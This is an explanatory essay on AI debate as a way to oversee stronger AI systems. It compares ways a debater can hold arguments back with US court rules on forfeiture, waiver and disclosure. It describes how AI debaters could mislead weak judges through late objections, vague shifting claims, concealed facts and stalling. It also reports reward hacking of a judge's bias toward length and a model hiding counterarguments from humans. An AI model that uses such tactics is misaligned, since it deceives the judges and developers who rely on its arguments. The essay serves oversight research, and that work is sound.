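# Litigation rules on waiver, new arguments and disclosure as models for AI debate

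## What is an AI debate, and what does it mean to hold an argument back?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever has to check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or one defends an answer while the other attacks it, and a weaker judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. The judge can be a person or a smaller AI model. In a debate with several turns, a debater may do better by holding something back, either temporarily or for good. Lawyers can benefit from doing the same, and courts have rules against it. A party who objects too late usually loses the objection, a reply brief may not open a new line of argument, and each side must disclose certain facts. Whether AI debate could use similar rules depends on how a debate works and what a debater can hold back.

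### The debate game

Developers train AI models in part by rewarding answers that a person or another model rates highly. This goes wrong once the model becomes more capable than its rater, because wrong answers that look right then earn the same reward as correct ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with rewards from a smaller, weaker model that read each solution. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and they call the general problem of supervising a system stronger than its supervisor *scalable oversight*.

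Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game as a way round the problem. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because the game is zero-sum, each agent has a reason to look for faults in the other's statements. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a matter for experiment in each new setting. An obvious problem for the proposal is that an agent could lie when its opponent has no turn left to refute the lie.

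"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches or the weather. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can check, and if Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The game is therefore designed so that debaters leave out nearly everything they could mention, and dropping a weaker point to make a stronger one is good play.

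A mathematical analogy explains why one line can be enough. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Alone, *H* can answer only questions in the class P. If one agent may supply a statement *x* for *H* to check, *H* can answer questions in the class NP, which have the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), or "some *x* passes the check". If a second agent may reply with *y*, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), or "some opening statement survives every possible reply". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question and both agents play perfectly, *H* can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

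In a debate about counting primes, Alice states how many primes there are up to some large number and how many there are up to half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves is also wrong. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after enough halvings they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) still describes debate this way, as a means of breaking complex questions into simpler claims that a judge can settle directly. In the idealised game, holding an argument back never makes a wrong answer win, because the debater with the right answer has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does. This guarantee does not extend to real debates, where judges are fallible and debaters miss things.

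### Debate in training and debate for a verdict

Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way to train models. Once trained, the model can answer without a debate. In the version that Kenton and colleagues tested, one model plays both the proposer, who writes a solution, and the critic, who argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge votes eight times. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training then makes the outputs that earned more reward more likely. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training against the true answers. Accuracy also held up as training continued, unlike in the version without a critic. The critic needed a word limit, because in early runs without one its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting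 the judge's bias toward length.

Other researchers use debate only to reach a verdict. They prompt existing models to argue, without training them, and measure whether reading the arguments improves the judge's decisions. The results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer brought no improvement. Weaker AI judges gained little in most settings and sometimes got worse. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate on programming and logic tasks helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The judge did about as well when the rebuttals were removed.

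That last result is weak evidence that the timing of arguments hardly matters, because a verdict-only experiment doesn't reward a model for learning to time its arguments. Elasky and colleagues leave the value of rebuttals in training outside their scope. In training, if an objection saved for the final turn wins more votes, the model will tend to start saving objections, even if nobody wanted it to. The debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained reason in a private text, which neither the judge nor the opponent sees, before they write the visible turn. Such a debater can "know" of a flaw, in the sense that the flaw appears in its private reasoning, and still leave it out of the visible turn.

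### Four ways to hold back

Suppose an AI system proposes a change to a company's software. The program currently looks up a user's access rights in a database at every request. The change makes the program faster by keeping a copy of those rights in memory for ten minutes. An AI proposer defends the change, an AI critic looks for flaws in it, and a smaller model judges whether it is safe to adopt. The debate has four turns, with the proposer first and the critic last. The critic knows that when an administrator revokes someone's access, that person can still open files for up to ten minutes.

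*Strategic withholding* means keeping back an argument, objection or fact because delay or silence improves one's chance of winning. The critic might spend its first turn on minor complaints and bring up the ten-minute gap only in its last turn. This is a *late argument*, one that a debater saves for a turn to which the opponent cannot reply. Here the objection is true, so the judge may well reach the right verdict. But suppose the program wipes the stored copy whenever an administrator revokes access. Then the objection is false, and the proposer could show this in a sentence but has no turn left to do so. A weak judge may be unable to tell from the transcript whether the objection is true. The proposer can do the same in any format that gives it the last word. When both sides write their turns simultaneously, as Elasky and colleagues had them do, neither can answer what the other writes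 in the final round.

A *reserved objection* is one that the critic holds back as a backup. The critic doesn't mention the gap because it expects to win on something else, such as a missing test. It raises the gap only if the case is going badly, perhaps by asking for a new hearing after the judge has approved the change. If the missing test is enough to win, the critic never raises the gap, and the company may then add the test and adopt the change with the flaw still in it. Lawyers call this sandbagging, though AI researchers usually use that word for a model deliberately underperforming on a test.

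The proposer can also hold things back. It might write that the change "keeps access rights current" without saying more. If the critic attacks the ten-minute gap, the proposer explains that "current" meant current to within ten minutes. If the critic doesn't question the phrase, the judge assumes that access rights are updated immediately. This is a *shifting position*, a claim that a debater leaves vague so that it can fix the meaning later to suit the attack. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn of a related trick, in which a term changes definition between parts of an argument, so the argument looks valid but isn't. Some debate designs counter these tactics with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate.

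Irving and colleagues measured how much it helps the honest side in a debate when the liar must commit to a claim in advance. In their toy experiment with images of handwritten digits, two programs took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to a judge that could not see the rest of the image. One program argued for the true digit and the other, the liar, for a false one. The honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could leave its claim open and win if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

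A *concealed fact* is one that harms a debater's own side and that the debater never intends to reveal. Suppose the proposer, while preparing the change, ran a trial in which a dismissed employee's account opened a file six minutes after losing access. The proposer never mentions the trial in the debate. The critic has not seen the trial, and in another debate it might not have found the gap on its own. A deadline would not bring out the trial, because the proposer does not plan to reveal it later.

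Debate researchers have described parts of this problem. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists stalling and providing evidence selectively among the ways a debate can fail. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that debaters may still choose which correct claims to present and in what order, though their main concern is what else a judge takes in on the way to a correct verdict. Buhl and colleagues describe a model that avoids certain good counterarguments throughout training because it does not want humans to know about them. This model gives up reward to stay silent and is not trying to win, so its silence is not strategic withholding, and a rule that penalizes late arguments would probably do little against it. Obfuscated arguments are not strategic withholding either. They are long, flawed arguments whose error neither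 debater can feasibly find, so neither can be holding the error back.

### Courts as a model

A civil lawsuit in the United States starts with the pleadings, in which the plaintiff files a complaint and the defendant answers it and states any defences. The parties then exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. If the case doesn't settle or end early on a motion, it goes to trial, where a jury or the trial judge decides the facts. The loser may appeal. An appeal court normally works from the trial record and takes no new evidence. The party appealing files an opening brief, the other side files an answering brief, and the first party may close with a reply brief. This gives the appeal the same structure as a three-turn AI debate with a rebuttal.

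Irving and colleagues thought legal argument a useful comparison, because in court experts explain details to judges and jurors who lack their knowledge. But they noted that the debaters in their game choose what to argue for and may even agree with each other, whereas a lawyer must argue the client's side. A debater in their game also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, so it loses nothing by leaving the others unanswered.

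Cullen O'Keefe's short forum post *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* (2020) took the comparison further. Evidence law governs what a jury may hear. It lets in anything relevant by default, and most of it consists of exceptions. Many of these exist because people weigh certain material badly, such as a defendant's character when the question is what the defendant did. O'Keefe suggested that the exceptions, which grew out of long experience with high-stakes argument, show what kinds of argument to watch for in AI debate. Developers could train debaters not to make such arguments, or a mediator could screen them out before the judge sees them.

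A commenter asked why anyone should believe that these rules had evolved towards truth. The rules may have come to serve the legal system's purposes better, but those purposes presumably have a complicated relationship to truth, and the people who changed the rules could have been wrong about which evidence misleads. O'Keefe answered that truth is the declared aim of the evidence rules and accounts for most of them, with exceptions such as the privilege that protects a client's conversations with a lawyer. O'Keefe held that the legal system pursues its other goals mainly outside the evidence rules, for instance through statutes of limitations, which serve finality. Another reader liked the idea but noted that evidence law is specialised to questions of guilt and innocence and may not generalise.

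O'Keefe's answer is a fair defence of evidence law, but it is a much weaker defence of rules about waiver and late argument. Those rules belong mostly to procedure, which often serves goals other than truth. A court may refuse a late objection to spare the other party a surprise, to save its own time, or simply to end the case. The designer of a debate can therefore learn less than it seems from the fact that courts have kept such a rule for generations.

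Some of those goals carry over to AI debate better than others. Saving human judges' time still matters. Finality matters less, since a developer can usually rerun a debate about a code change the next day. Fairness to the parties hardly applies, because if the critic misses a deadline and loses a good objection, the harm falls on the people who run the software.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared AI debates with and without a waiver or forfeiture rule. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) opens by complaining that alignment research has generally overlooked law, which seems justified here. The AI judges in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) were, however, told to note "dropped arguments", claims that the other side never answered, which resembles forfeiture. One condition in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across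 Languages?* (2026) required every turn to add something new, nearly the reverse of the courts' rule against new arguments in reply briefs, but that paper was studying repetition.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, come closest. In their debates about detective stories, a rebuttal could reinterpret evidence already presented but could not add any. They were studying rhetoric, and found that devices such as jargon and padding moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The ban on new evidence applied to all 68 debates, so the results cannot show what effect it had.

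## When does a debater gain by holding back?

The critic that has found the ten-minute gap in the access-rights change can raise it at once or save it for what it expects to be the last turn. The better choice depends on how likely it is that another turn will follow. Suppose that raising the gap early, when the proposer can answer and the critic can answer back, would give the critic a 60% chance of winning. Saving it would give the critic an 80% chance if nobody could reply, but only a 55% chance if another turn followed and the proposer got the last word.

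Let *p* be the probability that another turn follows. A critic that waits wins with probability

0.55*p* + 0.80(1 − *p*) = 0.80 − 0.25*p*

The critic gains by waiting whenever *p*, the probability that another turn follows, is below 0.8. In a debate with a fixed number of turns, *p* is zero at the end, so waiting raises the critic's chances from 0.60 to 0.80.

The threshold depends heavily on the 55% win rate for a late objection that gets an answer. If that rate is 59%, *p* has to reach about 0.95. If it is 60% or more, the critic loses nothing by waiting, even when a reply is certain. The chance of another turn therefore deters delay only if a late objection does worse against a reply than an early one does. Extra turns also take up the judge's time. If the designer draws lots after every turn and the debate continues with probability 0.8, they should expect four more turns on average at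 each draw.

A bar on late arguments can remove the incentive to wait. Suppose the judge disregards any objection that first appears in the last turn. A critic that waits then has only its minor complaints to rely on, and these win, say, 40% of the time, so waiting now lowers its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. With these numbers, the critic does worse by waiting as long as the judge catches more than half of the late objections. Checking whether a point appeared earlier in a transcript is usually easier than checking whether it is true. A critic could still get round the bar by writing something vague about "stale data" in its first turn and explaining what it meant in its last.

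Neither device helps when a debater conceals a fact. Suppose the proposer knows of a trial in which a dismissed employee's account still opened a file. It wins 70% of the time if the trial stays hidden and 30% of the time if the trial comes out. Those chances don't depend on whether another turn follows, because the proposer never plans to mention the trial. The bar could even help the proposer, since a critic that learned of the trial just before its last turn would be too late to mention it.

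### Debates without a known last turn

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) proposed rewarding AI debaters so that they argue as though the opponent might still reply. Their own debaters were people, mostly from a university debating team, arguing about short stories the judge had not read. After each round, the judge decided whether to stop, with a small score penalty for continuing. Michael and colleagues thought this kept debaters under pressure not to lie, because they could never be sure of having the last word.

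How much pressure it created is less clear. The debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. If the chance of another round was constant, it was about 63%, which is too low to deter the critic in the invented example. But the chance probably varied, since a judge who is 95% sure is likely to stop, and the debaters could see how confident the judge was after each round.

Of the debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer, 25% ended after a single round. Another 8% ended immediately after the judge changed sides, before anyone could answer whatever had changed the judge's mind. Michael and colleagues suggested requiring one more round in both situations. Requiring it after a change of sides seems to be a way to deter late arguments with little extra debate, because it adds a turn only when a late argument has worked. In the example, the other debater could always reply to a late objection that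 changed the judge's mind, so the critic would do better to speak early. The requirement has no effect when the judge was already leaning the critic's way. If the designer sets a maximum number of rounds, as is usually necessary in practice, the debaters again know which turn is the last.

Some AI debate experiments still use a fixed number of rounds. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that the debate would last three rounds. The same prompt told them not to write closing summaries because more rounds would follow, but a debater could identify the last round by counting.

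### When order matters, and when stalling pays

A debater gains by holding an argument back only if the order of arguments affects the verdict. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* contains a simple model, the *feature debate*, that shows when it does. The world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, and the question is what value some function of them takes. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, *N* each. They can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. At the end the judge works out the average value of the function given the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to that average scores higher. The judge naively ignores the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal.

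If the function depends on at most *N* features, the true answer wins, since either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the access-rights change is safe only if twelve separate parts of the program all handle revoked access correctly, and they do. The proposer has to go through all twelve, one per turn. If the proposer has only eleven turns, a critic arguing that the change is unsafe can win by never mentioning any of the parts, without having to time a disclosure.

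A debater can stall by stating a fact that suggests a serious problem and leaving out a second fact that resolves it. The critic might truthfully point out that the software library behind the change once had a security hole. The proposer then has to use a turn to show that the company uses a repaired version. The critic has used a turn too, but it had no better use for it, while the proposer needed its own turn for one of the twelve parts. The proposer loses more if the explanation takes several turns, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* constructs questions on which answering a single misleading fact takes the honest side as many turns as the question's designer chooses. A limit on the number of objections might prevent this, but a deadline for new arguments would not, because the critic can start stalling in its first turn.

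The second debater in a feature debate never does worse than it would by going first, since it chooses each feature after seeing the opponent's. If swapping the order moves the judge's final estimate by some amount under best play, the debate can be wrong by at least half that amount. A developer can therefore check a debate without knowing the true answer, by running it in both orders and distrusting the result if the verdict changes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that sequential debate between actual language models also favours the second debater.

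In one version of the model, the advantage of holding back disappears because the features are independent pieces of evidence, each of which moves the judge by a fixed amount whatever else the judge has heard. Each debater then picks its strongest pieces, and the total is the same in any order. Debaters can gain from timing when one argument changes how much another moves the judge. For example, the ten-minute gap counts for a lot unless the program wipes the stored copy when access ends, in which case it counts for nothing. Most objections in a technical debate are probably like this, since most have a possible answer.

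### Room for only two arguments

If an answer can cancel an objection, the judge needs some way to decide which answers count. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) worked out the best rules for a judge who has time for only two arguments. Their question has five aspects, each favouring either debater 1 or debater 2. That makes 2⁵ = 32 possible states, which all count equally. The debater with at least three aspects in its favour should win. Both debaters know the state, but the judge does not. A debater can only point to an aspect that favours it, so it can't lie or concede anything. A judge with time for three arguments could ask one debater for three favourable aspects and never be wrong.

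The judge fixes in advance which arguments will win. A *mistake* is a state in which the wrong debater wins when both play as well as they can. A judge who always chose the same side would make 16 mistakes.

Suppose only debater 1 speaks. If any two favourable aspects are enough to win, debater 1 wrongly wins in all ten states where it has exactly two. The judge makes fewer mistakes by requiring two aspects from the same group, either {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. Debater 1 then never wrongly loses, because any three aspects include two from one group. It wrongly wins in only four states, where its two aspects are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. Four mistakes is the fewest possible with one speaker.

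If the debaters each give one argument simultaneously, as they do in some AI debate protocols, the minimum is five, counting a state decided by the equivalent of a coin toss as half a mistake. If debater 1 speaks first and debater 2 replies, the minimum is three. One rule that achieves it is this:

| Debater 1 points to | Debater 2 wins only by replying with | So debater 1 wins if its favourable aspects include |
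|---|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or aspect 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or aspect 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or aspect 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

When aspects 1, 2 and 5 favour debater 1 and aspects 3 and 4 favour debater 2, debater 1 correctly wins by pointing to aspect 1. Only aspect 2 would answer that, and debater 2 can't use it because it favours debater 1. When aspects 1, 3 and 5 favour debater 1 instead, debater 2 can answer 1 with 2, and either 3 or 5 with 4. Debater 1 then loses whatever it says, although it has the majority, and this is one of the three mistakes. In the other two, debater 1 wins with only two aspects in its favour, either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4.

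Under the rule, a reply's force depends on which argument it answers, even though the five aspects carry equal weight and are unrelated. For example, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 successfully answers the other. This is because the judge can also infer from a reply which arguments the debater lacked. When debater 1 points to aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 3, the judge learns that debater 2 didn't have aspect 2, because debater 2 would have used it. Debater 1 therefore has aspects 1 and 2, debater 2 has aspect 3, and aspects 4 and 5 are unknown. Debater 1 has the majority in three of the four remaining states.

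The same applies to the software debate. If the critic raises the ten-minute gap and the proposer replies that the program now runs five times faster, the reply may be true and important, but the proposer has also nearly admitted to having no answer to the gap. A judge who only added up the good points on each side would miss this.

Glazer and Rubinstein thought people already reason this way, and asked students in Tel Aviv some questions. In one, the students had to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. They had equally good evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but could cite only one city. Of 38 students, half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. The students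 may have assumed that neighbouring cities have similar schools, so another question replaced cities with expert reports on which of two television channels was better on each weekday. Against a report on Tuesday, about 69% of 58 students preferred to reply with the report on Wednesday than the one on Thursday. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later account of the same model, about 66% thought the best reply to praise for one musician in a band was criticism of the musician standing next to him.

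The groups were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein asked for more experiments. The students also chose what to say as debaters, so their choices don't show how they would have judged the replies.

The model gives only limited support to letting the other side reply. Three mistakes is not much better than four, and the rule in the table above is hard to remember and has no meaning in ordinary language. Glazer and Rubinstein also tried a simpler rule, in which a debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. That rule makes seven mistakes, compared with four when a single speaker must name two cities from the same group. So with a rule simple enough to put in a judge's instructions, the judge in this model does better without the reply.

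Their most useful result for AI debate may be an aside. In it, debater 1 may claim that three aspects support it without proving any of them, and debater 2 wins only by showing that one of these claims is false. This debate produces no mistakes and requires at most one proof. It closely resembles the design that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which a debater makes claims and loses if the opponent refutes one. It works because debater 2 knows all five aspects. If only debater 1 knew that aspect 4 went against it, it could claim aspect 4 as support and debater 2 would be unable to refute the claim.

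### Assuming the worst of silence

When the opponent doesn't know the fact, the judge's only evidence is the debater's silence. Economists have studied the same problem with sellers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may not lie, but may be vague. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. A seller who expects buyers to think like this will state the exact number, unless the box is empty and it makes no difference.

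The argument is known as *unravelling*, because sellers disclose one after another, starting with the best. The seller with 100 apples gains by disclosing. Silence then means 99 at most, so the seller with 99 discloses too, and so on down. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, and suggested that models of this kind could also describe courtroom battles. Sellers disclose without any law requiring it, as long as the buyer assumes the worst about a silent seller, much as courts sometimes allow a jury to do when a party withholds evidence.

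A judge in an AI debate could in principle treat the proposer with the failed trial the same way. If the judge knows that the proposer ran a trial but didn't report the result, the judge should assume that the trial failed. The proposer then gains nothing by hiding the failure.

The judge may not know whether there was a trial. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something, and Grossman assumed that buyers know the seller has counted the apples. Without this knowledge, the judge can't tell a debater with bad news from one with no news. To take another invented example, suppose half of 200 proposed changes have a flaw, and a trial always finds it. If half of the proposers run a trial, and only those whose trial goes well report it, 150 stay silent, 50 because their trial failed and 100 because they never ran one. Half of those 100 also have a flawed change,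 so 100 of the 150 silent proposers, or 67%, have a flawed change. A proposer whose trial failed does better by staying silent than by admitting the flaw, which would make the judge certain of it. But if 190 of the 200 run a trial, only 105 stay silent and 95% of their changes are flawed, so hiding a failed trial gains very little.

A developer can therefore make silence more informative by requiring every proposer to run a trial, or by showing the judge a log of the trials that took place. Telling the judge to be suspicious works less well, because in the first case a judge who assumed that every silent proposer was hiding a failure would wrongly reject 50 sound changes.

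Unravelling can also fail when disclosure costs something. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats this and the previous problem as one, by modelling an uninformed party as a party with an infinite cost of disclosure. Each informed party has a private cost, and discloses if the value of its information, minus that cost, is at least what it would get by staying silent. With Grossman's apples, suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and that a label costs as much as 10 apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then leave the box unlabelled, and buyers pay for 9.5, the average for such boxes. After paying for a label, a seller with 20 apples would be left with the value of 10, which is more than 9.5, but a seller with 19 would be left with only 9. In a debate with a word limit, the cost is whatever else the debater could have said in the same space.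 Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure is possible despite disclosure costs when very bad outcomes are common enough.

Limited space creates a related problem. In a second version of his model, Milgrom let the buyer take in only a few of the salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst of those reported. This assumption is reasonable, but the buyer cannot tell whether an unreported result is mildly disappointing or disastrous. An AI judge that reads a short transcript about a large program has the same problem.

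Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, found that unravelling can fail even when disclosure is free, if products have several qualities and customers want different things. Unravelling requires everyone to agree on which news is good. If some judges care mostly about speed and others about security, a proposer might prefer to leave all of them uncertain.

All of these results assume a judge who reasons correctly about silence, and people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information, at least without repeated feedback, and senders' guesses about how receivers would act were accurate on average. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, Dranove and Jin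 (2010) took it as given that sellers mostly do not disclose as the theory predicts, and asked why.

AI judges may be easier to correct than human ones, because a developer can give them the feedback that the receivers lacked. The developer could train a judge on thousands of debates in which one side has a fact to hide that the developer knows, and reward the judge for reaching the right verdict anyway. But the debaters would also be learning, and a debater that can predict how suspicious its silence will make the judge can work out when hiding a fact is still worthwhile.

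## How do courts make parties object in time?

US courts set a deadline for objections, and a party that misses it usually loses the objection, whatever its reason for staying silent. This mostly spares judges from guessing what a silent party is hiding, as they must when they assume the worst about silence. To raise an issue on appeal, a party must first have raised it in the trial court, on time and specifically enough. Lawyers call this *issue preservation*.

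### What counts as an objection

Suppose a witness begins to repeat what a neighbour told her about an accident. This is hearsay, which a court normally keeps out if someone objects. Under the federal rule, reproduced in Indiana University's *Rule 103. Rulings on Evidence*, the opposing lawyer must promptly object or ask the judge to strike the answer, and must state the specific ground unless the context makes it obvious. If the judge keeps the testimony out, the side that wanted it must tell the judge what the witness would have said. After a definite ruling, neither side has to repeat its objection or its account of the excluded testimony. If nobody objects, the hearsay stays in the record, and vLex's *§ 6.02 Objections* explains that the jury may give it whatever weight it thinks it deserves.

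A party must alert the trial judge to an issue and also seek a ruling on it, according to *Preservation Rules in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Speir and Mohebbi, 2015). Raising an argument and then dropping it does not preserve it for appeal, and neither does raising it vaguely or in passing. Raising a related argument usually isn't enough either. In one case from the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeal court, a party that had complained at trial about how the judge analysed a rule could not argue on appeal that the rule didn't apply at all.

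In *Singleton v. Wulff* (1976), Justice Blackmun stated the general principle that a federal appeal court does not consider an issue that the trial court has not decided. Two doctors had sued over a Missouri law that denied public funding for some abortions. The state official they sued argued only that the doctors had no right to bring the case, and the trial judge agreed. The appeal court disagreed and went on to hold the law unconstitutional, although the official had not yet needed to defend it. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on the law, because the official might have had evidence or arguments that no court had heard. But Blackmun wrote "We announce no general rule" and left it to the appeal courts to decide, case by case, when to hear a new issue.

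### Silence and agreement

In *United States v. Olano* (1993), the trial judge let two alternate jurors sit in on the jury's deliberations, on condition that they did not take part. A federal rule forbade this, but no defence lawyer objected. Two of the defendants complained about it on appeal, after they were convicted.

Justice O'Connor used the case to distinguish waiver from forfeiture, which lawyers often confuse. *Waiver* means intentionally giving up a known right. *Forfeiture* means failing to claim a right in time, whether or not the failure was deliberate. If a defendant waives a rule, departing from it is no longer an error, so an appeal court has nothing to correct. After a forfeiture, the error remains, and an appeal court may still correct it under the plain error doctrine if it is obvious and serious enough.

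Forfeiture also shifts the burden of proof. The party that stayed silent must normally show that the error affected the outcome. If it had objected in time, the other side would have had to show that the error did no harm. In Olano's case nobody knew whether the alternates had influenced the jury, so the defendants lost. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the decision, thought that after a timely objection the government would have found it very hard to prove that the alternates made no difference.

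| What the party did in the trial court | Label | What an appeal court normally does |
|---|---|---|
| Objected in time and gave the ground | Preserved | Reviews the point, and the other side must show that any error did no harm |
| Stayed silent | Forfeited | Corrects only a plain error, and the silent party must show harm |
| Proposed the step or expressly agreed to it | Waived | Refuses to review the point |

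The doctrine of *invited error* applies when a party asks a trial court to do something and then complains about it on appeal. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Turrey* (2025) treats this as waiver if the defendant both caused the error and gave up a known right. Joseph Turrey's lawyer provided clear evidence of the second condition by telling the judge that not objecting to a great deal of hearsay was "just a strategic choice", because the defence wanted the jury to have the whole interviews, according to the trial record quoted in Devin's Digest (2025).

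In *United States v. Teerlink*, the defendant's lawyer had joined the prosecution in proposing how to explain "proof beyond a reasonable doubt" to the jury (Eid, 2025). The wording resembled language that appeal courts had often criticised, and on appeal the defendant argued that it made the government's task too easy. The lawyer had stated in a footnote to the proposed instructions that they seemed correct, but that the defendant was not giving up the right to plain-error review. Eid gave the footnote no effect, because otherwise every lawyer would add one and trial judges would have to hunt for errors in wording that the parties themselves had requested.

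The Tenth Circuit inferred a knowing waiver because the defendant had proposed the wording and had not objected to it before the appeal. This stretches the idea of waiver, since the lawyer apparently hadn't noticed anything wrong. There is a good case for holding parties responsible for what they propose, whether or not they noticed the problem. A party can also waive an argument by agreeing to someone else's proposal. State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports a Sixth Circuit decision applying the principle that a defendant who expressly agrees with a judge's proposed course of action waives the argument against it.

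A party can also lose a claim in a later court because it did not raise the claim properly in an earlier one. This is called *procedural default*, and it matters most when state prisoners ask federal courts to review their convictions. But the party must have had a real chance to speak, which was the issue in the US Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Pitchford v. Cain*. At a murder trial in Mississippi, the defence objected that the prosecutor was removing black jurors because of their race, and the prosecutor gave other reasons. Criminal Legal News' *SCOTUS Holds Mississippi Supreme Court Unreasonably Applied Batson and Unreasonably Found Waiver* reports that the judge twice cut the defence lawyer off, remarking that the arguments were already "clear in the record". The state's highest court later held that the defendant had waived any challenge to the prosecutor's reasons. The US Supreme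 Court found this unreasonable by five votes to four because, as Denning's *Case Summary* explains, the trial judge had given the lawyer no opportunity to rebut those reasons.

### Why courts punish silence

James Puckett pleaded guilty to armed bank robbery, and in return prosecutors agreed that he qualified for a shorter sentence because he had accepted responsibility. In the almost three years before he was sentenced, he helped another man in a scheme to defraud the Postal Service. The prosecutor then opposed the reduction, and the judge refused it. Puckett's lawyer did not argue until the appeal that the government had broken its agreement. In *Puckett v. United States* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Puckett had forfeited this argument by not raising it in the trial court. He also couldn't show that the breach had lengthened his sentence, since the trial judge had said that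 such reductions were almost unknown for people who committed further crimes.

Scalia gave several reasons for insisting on a prompt objection. The prosecutor might have forgotten the promise, in which case a reminder would have solved the problem. If the two sides disagreed about what the agreement required, the trial judge was in the best position to establish the facts. If the government had broken the agreement and the breach could not be fixed, the trial judge could have let Puckett withdraw his plea, without the delay and cost of an appeal. Finally, a party should not be able to stay silent, see whether it likes the result, and complain only if it doesn't. Scalia called this "sandbagging", and it is the same tactic as a reserved objection in AI debate.

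Nothing in the opinion suggests that Puckett's lawyer was sandbagging, but a court can find a forfeiture without knowing why a party stayed silent. This would be convenient in AI debate, because a developer would not have to search a debater's private reasoning for signs that it had held an objection back. But an honest debater that missed a flaw would lose the objection just as a scheming one would. Justice Souter, dissenting, thought that holding the government to its agreements was worth the risk that some defendants would game the system.

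The requirement to object is older than these reasons for it. *Considering New Issues on Appeal* (Martineau, 1987) traces it to an English procedure in which the losing party accused the judge personally of giving a false judgment. The higher court considered whether the judge had made an error, not whether the right side had won, and a judge could hardly have erred by failing to do something nobody had requested. There was also no word-for-word record of a trial, so a party that wanted to challenge a ruling had to get its objection written down at the time. In England's separate courts of equity, an appeal reopened the whole case, and the higher court could decide it on a point that neither side had raised. American courts mostly copied the first procedure. The designer of an AI debate wants the right answer, which is closer to the purpose of an appeal in equity.

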